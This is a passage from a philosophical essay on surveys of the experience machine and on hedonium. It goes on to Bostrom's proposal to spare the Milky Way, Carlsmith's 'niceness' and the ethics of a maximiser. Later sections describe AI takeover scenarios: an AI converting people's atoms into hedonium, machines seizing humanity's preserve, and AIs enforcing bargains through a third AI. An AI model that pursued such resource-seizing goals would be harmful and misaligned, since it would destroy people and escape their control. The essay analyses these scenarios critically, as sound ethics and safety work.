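The Monaco version is the most revealing. The artist's life is real and presumably very enjoyable, so students who cared about reality, pleasure or both had reason to leave, yet half stayed. This suggests that something besides reality and pleasure affected their choice. The result doesn't support hedonism, because a hedonist would have little reason to stay either. With only 24 students, though, the true share who would stay could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

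De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to abandon the life they know, whether or not it is real. In another version, he told participants that life outside the machine was nothing like the life they had experienced so far, and 59% chose to stay in the machine. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he still argues that status quo bias may explain why people refuse Nozick's machine, and adds that risk aversion may also explain it.

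Basil Smith argued in 2011 that wanting to stay in the machine need not be irrational, because people who leave lose all their friends and have to start again in an unfamiliar place. In his survey of a varied group of people in two countries, 71% preferred to stay when leaving meant starting anew. The students with the mugs had no good reason to prefer the one they happened to receive, but people often have good reasons to prefer their own friends to strangers.

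### Choosing for a stranger

The reversal test also has the weakness that it makes status quo bias favour the machine instead of removing the bias. Dan Weijers tried to find a question in which the bias favoured neither the machine nor reality. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), he gave seven versions of the choice to first-year marketing and philosophy students, each of whom answered only one.

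Of the 79 students who read Nozick's original version, 84% chose reality. Many gave reasons that ignored its instructions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused doubted some part of the story, such as whether the machine would keep working. Weijers also thought that 10% had imagined too much, because they found the machine scary or unnatural. The encyclopedia objects that this may be a fair reason to refuse, since Nozick's own complaint was partly that the machine's world is artificial.

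Another 77 students read about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He now has to spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and he won't remember choosing. The students had to say what would be best for Boris, ignoring effects on his family and friends. About 55% recommended the machine.

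Support for the machine rose from 16% to 55%, but the two stories differ in several ways, so we can't attribute the whole rise to status quo bias. In an earlier experiment, Weijers separately tested the effect of Boris's past. When Boris had already spent half his life in a machine, 60% of 124 students recommended the machine, compared with 48% of 93 when he had not. A difference that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Weijers concludes only that the story of Boris gives no strong evidence for or against theories that only experience matters to well-being.

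Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that Boris would be much happier in the machine, so someone could value reality for its own sake and still think that he should give up reality for so much extra pleasure. Rowland calls this view "Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism". To test it, Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Seventy-three (90%) chose reality. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box by accident or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

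The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the survey badly flawed because it didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. But Rowland also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Indifferent people should also have split about evenly between the two boxes.

A more serious problem is that Boris loses nothing by choosing reality. Someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should still choose reality, in case they are wrong. Rowland's result is good evidence that most people think reality matters, or at least might matter, but it doesn't show that they think it matters much.

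The table shows which option each consideration favours, along with the share of people who chose the machine:

| Scenario | Valuing reality | Wanting more pleasure | Keeping one's current life | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine (Weijers) | Reality | Machine | Reality | 16% |
| In the machine, really a prisoner (De Brigard) | Reality | Machine | Machine | 87% |
| In the machine, really an artist in Monaco (De Brigard) | Reality | Reality | Machine | 50% |
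| Boris, happier in the machine (Weijers) | Reality | Machine | Neither | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy either way (Rowland) | Reality | Neither | Neither | 10% |

The samples and wordings differ too much for precise comparisons, but the pattern is what we would expect if people cared about all three. Nearly everyone chooses reality when it has no disadvantage, and about half give it up for a much happier life. *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson, 2018) describes how hedonists have cited the conflicting results as evidence that there is no widespread intuition against their theory, but the last row of the table is hard to reconcile with that claim.

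### Pills, friends and philosophers

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared an experience machine with a pill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% of their participants would accept the machine and 53% would take the pill. Pills are more familiar than tanks and electrodes, which may explain part of the difference. But the pill also leaves people's perception of the world intact. Someone who takes it keeps their real friends and job, but feels better about them than the facts warrant. The encyclopedia therefore treats the pill as a different choice, between pleasure and having appropriate feelings. Accepting the pill is even weaker evidence that people want hedonium than accepting the machine, because the pill lets them keep almost everything else they value.

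In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers looked at how much friends and family affect the choice. He asked 140 Americans on Mechanical Turk about a machine that had no other real people in it but offered much more enjoyment, freedom from illness and improved versions of everyone they liked. Of the 140, 42% said that accepting would be best for them, compared with 16% of the students who had read Nozick's original version. Another 101 people read the same story, except that all their friends and family had already entered their own machines and would never be in contact with them again. The share who would accept rose to 68%.

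Weijers infers that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, because the share of people who chose it fell from 58% to 32%. But that share doesn't measure how much people value reality, since a slight change in how much everyone valued it could switch many people who were nearly undecided. The result still suggests that many people who refuse the machine are reluctant to leave particular people rather than reality in general.

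In *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), Weijers imagines that every other human being has gone. You can stay in your real, familiar surroundings or enter a machine that simulates your old relationships, with equal pleasure either way. He had no survey results for this case, but he expects you to choose the simulated friends, and concludes that people matter more than reality does. If he is right, the experiments weaken Nozick's claim that people insist on reality, which helps defenders of hedonium. But they also suggest that people care a great deal about company, which hedonium might not even seem to have.

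Philosophers are less willing to enter than most of the groups in these experiments. Of the 1,642 philosophers who answered the question in 2020, about 13% said they would enter or leaned towards entering, 77% said they wouldn't or leaned against it, and 10% gave some other answer (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*). David Bourget and David Chalmers say in *Editors' thoughts* that they left the details of the machine to each reader. They also wonder whether they should have asked if it is rational to enter, rather than "would you enter?".

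Given that wording, even a hedonist might answer no. A classical utilitarian could probably do more for everyone's happiness outside the machine, for example by persuading two other people to enter. So the 77% may include people who think only pleasure is good.

Philosophers' training also doesn't seem to help them much with this question. Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports evidence that experts are not immune to the biases that affect other people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his results, philosophers gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the case, and were only slightly more consistent than laypeople. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople had failed to imagine the case as described. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son", although the instructions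 were to ignore them.

### From the machine to a universe of bliss

These experiments asked what would be best for one person, usually without considering anyone else. None asked about hedonium, uniform bliss or what the far future should contain. Rowland's result in particular suggests that most people don't think pleasure is the only thing that makes their lives go well. That supports the critics' premise that human values have several components, but it doesn't show how much value would be left if only one component remained.

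The format of the questions is partly responsible. Suppose one person thinks life in the machine would be 95% as good as the best real life, and another thinks it would be worth nothing. Both would choose reality. Researchers could tell them apart by adapting the gamble that defines the scale from extinction to the best future. They could offer people a choice between a guaranteed life in the machine and a gamble that leads to either the best real life or immediate death, and ask how likely the best real life would have to be for them to gamble. The first person would require a chance above 95%, while the second would accept any chance above zero.

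De Brigard's prison scenario is a rough test of whether people think a life without contact with reality is worthless. If they did, they should choose prison over the machine, unless they thought life in prison was worse than no life at all. But 87% preferred the machine. Status quo bias could explain part of that result, and the machine offered a whole familiar life, not just pleasure. Even so, the result is some evidence that people don't regard a life as worthless just because it lacks one important good.

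If a survey asked directly about hedonium, some people would call it worthless because they doubted that it could feel anything. In the PhilPapers survey, 39% of the philosophers who answered a question about other minds accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27% rejected it or leaned against it. For flies, 35% accepted or leaned towards consciousness and 38% rejected it or leaned against it. A useful survey would have to make sure that people were judging the value of simple, artificial pleasure and not whether it was possible.

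People may also answer abstract questions carelessly. Weijers has asked people without philosophical training whether an event can make their lives worse if it never affects their experience. He says they answer confidently, but often contradict themselves when he asks about someone insulting them behind their backs without their ever finding out. A question about galaxies of bliss is even more abstract, so people may answer it carelessly too.

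Even if nearly everyone rejected hedonium in a careful survey, a classical utilitarian could still say that most people are wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore presents Nozick's argument as an inference to the best explanation. If so many people value reality for its own sake, perhaps the best explanation is that it really is valuable. Status quo bias might instead explain why they refuse the machine, but it can't explain Rowland's result if Boris's divided past removed the bias.

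Nozick says that contact with reality is important whether or not we want it, and that we want it because it is important. So he would presumably have said the same if most people had chosen the machine.

Surveys matter more to critics such as Yudkowsky, who judge the future by human values, but people's answers may change as technology becomes more familiar. In Weijers's 2018 survey, people who were more interested in virtual reality were more likely to accept the machine, although he warns that he tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people may one day choose the machine. These critics would then have to say whether the future should follow the values of people today or of people who grew up with such machines.

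## Hedonium everywhere except the Milky Way

Even if hedonium is the best thing there could be, a machine designed to make as much of it as possible would have a use for the atoms in people's bodies, so critics say it would treat existing people as a paperclip maximizer would. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested a compromise that would spare them, in which nearly all of the accessible universe would become hedonium but humanity would keep the Milky Way.

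### The price of one galaxy

Bostrom considers an AI whose developers tell it to do whatever is morally right. Suppose it discovers that an act is right only if no other available act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. It might then convert everything into hedonium, and everyone would probably die. Bostrom would rather set aside "a small preserve, say the Milky Way", where humans and other animals could thrive for billions of years.

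Hedonists would give up very little by sparing the Milky Way. If every galaxy can hold the same amount of pleasure, sparing one galaxy out of *N* loses 1/*N* of the achievable value. Bostrom counted a hundred billion galaxies, which makes the loss 0.000000001%. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that about 20 billion are still within reach, which makes it 0.000000005%. He also calculates that the expansion of the universe carries about three galaxies out of reach every year, so sparing the Milky Way would lose a hedonist about as much value as setting out for other galaxies four months late.

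A hedonist who tried to take everything might also fail. Let *p* be the chance of success, and suppose failure would mean no hedonium. Trying to take everything then has an expected value of *p*, while the compromise is worth 1 − 1/*N*. With 20 billion galaxies, the hedonist should accept the compromise unless the chance of failure is less than one in 20 billion.

### Whether sparing it would be wrong

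Sparing the Milky Way is still wrong on the theory Bostrom assumes, because converting it to hedonium would produce more pleasure. He accepts that anyone who prefers this compromise doesn't always put morality first, but thinks they can still give it great weight.

Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, doubts this. He imagines Bostrom writing the last lines of the AI's program and choosing between hedonium everywhere and hedonium everywhere except the Milky Way. The choice affects only the Milky Way, so Häggström argues that nothing elsewhere should count. Choosing the preserve might mean that 10^24 beings thrive there when 10^45 even happier ones could have. On the assumed theory, he says, that would be far worse than every other immoral act ever committed on Earth. Pointing out how small a fraction of the universe is at stake may be no better than defending a murder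 by noting that billions of other people are still alive. Häggström nevertheless shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, and says he doesn't know what he would do.

Häggström is right about a strict utilitarian. Sparing the Milky Way loses the same amount of pleasure whether the other galaxies contain hedonium or nothing. The fraction of the universe spared matters only when the hedonist has to risk the other galaxies to convert the Milky Way, and Häggström's programmer takes no such risk.

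Diego Caleiro, commenting in *Superintelligence 24* (2015), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, called it "profoundly uncaring" to deny people their galaxy after they had filled the rest of the universe with good things. He suggested that if the universe is infinite, one more galaxy of hedonium adds only a finite amount to what already exists. Another reader replied that no finite action would then matter, which would excuse destroying the Milky Way as much as preserving it. Caleiro's better argument is that people may be more likely to create a good AI if they expect to keep some of the galaxy. That gives even a strict utilitarian a reason to promise it to them, but not an obvious reason to keep the promise once the AI is running.

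### What everyone else would get

For people who want a happy, free civilisation that lasts for billions of years, one galaxy is plenty. But someone who thinks hedonium is worthless, and that every further galaxy of love and knowledge is as valuable as the first, would consider the compromise one 20-billionth as good as filling every galaxy with love and knowledge. They would be just as satisfied if the galaxies outside the Milky Way were turned into paperclips instead.

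The compromise works only if one side needs very little. If both sides hold linear views, dividing the galaxies equally gives each side half of what it wants, which is no better in expectation than tossing a coin for all the galaxies. Both sides would still benefit from avoiding a war.

Shulman and Bostrom make a more generous proposal for a world shared with digital minds that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. They say simple utilitarianism implies giving these minds everything and letting humanity perish once it was no longer useful. They suggest instead that digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%, which would be two million of the 20 billion galaxies. A utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as the ideal, and Shulman and Bostrom think it might be more than 90% as good from an ordinary human perspective. Both sides have reason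 to agree in advance, while either might still turn out to be mistaken or lose a struggle for power.

Keeping the agreement would be harder, because the digital minds would vastly outnumber humans and think much faster. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it, though they ask whether it is acceptable to design minds to consent. Hedonium might be too simple to threaten anyone, but the machines that made and maintained it could later take the Milky Way too.

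Physics might eventually protect the preserve. According to Ord, gravity holds the Milky Way together with 54 other galaxies in the Local Group, and in about 150 billion years nothing from outside will be able to reach them. Until then, people would have to rely on the agreement. A hedonist who spared the whole group would give up only about one part in 360 million of the possible hedonium.

Some moral views are incompatible even in a universe this large. One member of the reading group imagined people who valued noble struggle and filled their galaxy with more suffering than happiness. A classical utilitarian could accept this, because if pain can be no more intense than pleasure, even a galaxy of dolorium would cancel out only one galaxy of hedonium. A negative utilitarian could not, because no amount of hedonium elsewhere would make up for the suffering. Shulman and Bostrom think any agreement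 should include measures to prevent the efficient production of misery.

### Being nicer than a paperclip maximizer

Bostrom's compromise changes how much the hedonists take. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith (2024) is more concerned with how a maximizer treats anyone who wants something different. He points out that the problem remains if we replace hedonium with "Fun", Yudkowsky's word for the varied, enjoyable future he hopes for, because human bodies are an inefficient source of Fun too.

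Valuing many things therefore doesn't make a maximizer safe. An AI that maximized friendship, knowledge and novelty could use our atoms to build wiser people who were better friends. On a linear view, it would maximize value by putting copies of the best possible society everywhere, including on Earth in place of ours.

Carlsmith describes an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by extremely slow aliens, whose society has something like factory farming. Fridman eventually agreed that he wouldn't simply slaughter them all to escape. Carlsmith calls this attitude niceness, and thinks a key part of it is giving some weight to what others want just because they want it. He doesn't think we should satisfy every preference equally, since some people are sadists. But he thinks we should avoid killing those who disagree with us, help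 them when we'd give up little by doing so, and respect the boundaries that let people with different values live together.

Carlsmith returns to his sect of people who like paperclips to show what this leaves unsettled. Its members work harder and cooperate better than everyone else, and they become the most powerful group on Earth without breaking any rules. Everyone else keeps a secure and very ample space of their own, but nearly all the galaxies become paperclips. Carlsmith considers this "a catastrophic waste of potential", but a very different kind of problem from killing people and taking what they own. He compares it to losing a race to settle uninhabited land.

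If the sect preferred hedonium, the result would be much like Bostrom's compromise. Nobody would have died to produce it, though people could still argue about whether it wasted the galaxies.

Niceness also applies to hedonium's critics. Carlsmith imagines Fridman waking up among peaceful aliens who feel no pain and little happiness, and who spend everything they have on paperclips. He thinks Fridman should mostly leave them alone, even though Fridman would get far more value out of their factories. By the same reasoning, critics who found a galaxy that hedonists had peacefully settled shouldn't seize it to make room for love and knowledge. Carlsmith allows force to prevent serious harm, such as the abuse of children or digital minds, but hedonium doesn't harm anyone merely by existing.

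Even if we agree to respect boundaries, we still have to decide where to draw them. Carlsmith says distant galaxies aren't ours in any meaningful sense, so it is unclear why humanity should get the Milky Way instead of the solar system or half the universe. One reader worried that someone could mass-produce the simplest creature whose boundaries others had to respect, and use the copies to claim more and more space.

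Many people who reject utilitarianism would also allow the killing if the stakes were high enough. A footnote to *Being nicer than Clippy* mentions "threshold deontology", which forbids harming people unless doing so would achieve enough good. For instance, it might permit killing one person if that would save a large enough number of others. With Häggström's figure of 10^45 happy beings and roughly 10^10 people alive today, each death would make room for about 10^35 happy beings. That would exceed almost any threshold, unless the view counts saving lives but not creating them.

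A hedonist doesn't have to be ruthless. Hedonism is only a view about what makes a life good, and it doesn't imply that we may do anything to bring about the most pleasure. Classical utilitarians reach that conclusion because they also believe, as Bostrom's example assumes, that the right act is always the one with the best outcome. A hedonist could reject that belief and hold that hedonium is the best use of an empty galaxy, but that it would be wrong to kill anyone to make more.

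One reader of Carlsmith's essay, a utilitarian, replied that utilitarianism already includes this kind of tolerance, because people want the freedom to do as they like in their own homes. This reply works if utility means getting what we want. But a hedonist values freedom only for the pleasure it brings, and the same atoms would produce more pleasure as hedonium.

### What utilitarians say they would do

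Real utilitarians rarely sound like Bostrom's AI. The hedonistic utilitarian who hoped for growing, connected minds also promised to think for a long time before turning the universe into any sort of hedonium, because hedonism might be wrong. This utilitarian felt part of a shared project with others who care about the long-term future. Even if certain that hedonism was true, this utilitarian wouldn't betray them by creating a future they would reject.

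MacAskill has proposed that all of humanity do this kind of thinking in a "long reflection". He observes that people spend five minutes deciding where to have a two-hour dinner and months choosing a career, so a civilisation that might last billions of years could reasonably spend many centuries deciding what to do. Ord's figures suggest that a delay of a million years would put only about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach. A hedonist willing to wait a thousand years has already accepted the loss of about 3,000 galaxies, whereas sparing the Milky Way would mean giving up one.

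People might reflect for centuries and still choose hedonium. One supporter of the idea thinks the effective altruism movement is already on course to create it if and only if that turns out to be right. Under a related proposal, "viatopia", society would reach a position from which it can steer towards a wonderful future, without deciding in advance what that future will be. A commenter in *peterbarnett's shortform* largely agreed, but would still do some planning for "something like hedonium and acausal trade". Acausal trade is cooperation with agents one can never contact.

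Even a tiny doubt about hedonism can justify sparing a galaxy. Suppose a hedonist gives a probability *d* to a view on which a thriving civilisation in one galaxy achieves half of all possible value. Sparing the galaxy then gains 0.5 × *d* in expectation and loses about one 20-billionth, so it is worthwhile if *d* is greater than about one in ten billion. But if value on the rival view is proportional to resources, the galaxy holds only a 20-billionth of the possible value on that view too. The hedonist should then spare it only if the rival view is at least as likely as hedonism, unless killing its inhabitants counts as a further wrong. Both calculations assume that we can compare value across the two theories. Shulman and Bostrom warn that some ways of handling moral uncertainty would lead us to devote all resources to the most efficient minds, even if we thought this was probably a mistake.

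Cooperation is weaker evidence that utilitarians differ from paperclip maximizers. A paperclip maximizer with equally powerful rivals would also offer them galaxies to avoid a war. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, Carl Shulman described how two AIs that distrust each other could keep such a bargain by jointly building a third AI to enforce it, then taking turns handing it their resources a little at a time. Steven Byrnes worried that AIs that really care about boundaries would lose out to ruthless ones, which could respect boundaries when that was useful and ignore them when they could get away with it.

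To find out whether utilitarianism itself recommends restraint, we therefore have to imagine a utilitarian with no rivals and no doubts. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) discusses such cases. People often reject negative utilitarianism because it seems to imply that anyone who could painlessly destroy the world should do so. Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem, since it implies that one should kill everyone on Earth if one could replace them with beings whose total well-being was even slightly greater.

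Utilitarians discussed this objection in *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*. One respondent, writing about a case on the scale of galaxies, called the ruthless option "ludicrously monomaniacal and overconfident" and added that even fully convinced consequentialists would have wanted to commit in advance not to take it. Knutsson answered with a totalitarian leader who dominates the Earth and could replace everyone except a few like-minded allies. This leader no longer needs anyone's cooperation and, we can suppose, has no doubts about utilitarianism.

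An earlier commitment might still hold the leader back. Carlsmith mentions the philosopher Derek Parfit's story of a hitchhiker stranded in the desert, whom a driver will rescue only if the hitchhiker will really pay on reaching town. By then paying brings no further benefit, but people who wouldn't pay never get the ride. Similarly, utilitarians who would break their promises once they had enough power may never win the trust they need to get it, so they have a utilitarian reason to become people who keep such promises. That reason doesn't restrain a leader who gained power by luck or deception and never had to promise anything.

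One philosopher sympathetic to utilitarianism concludes that we needn't worry much about hedonistic utilitarians, even if their theory would worry us. These people also have doubts, friends and loyalties that aren't part of the theory. An AI built to follow only the theory would have nothing else to restrain it, and if it had no rivals, the theory would require it to turn the Milky Way into hedonium too.
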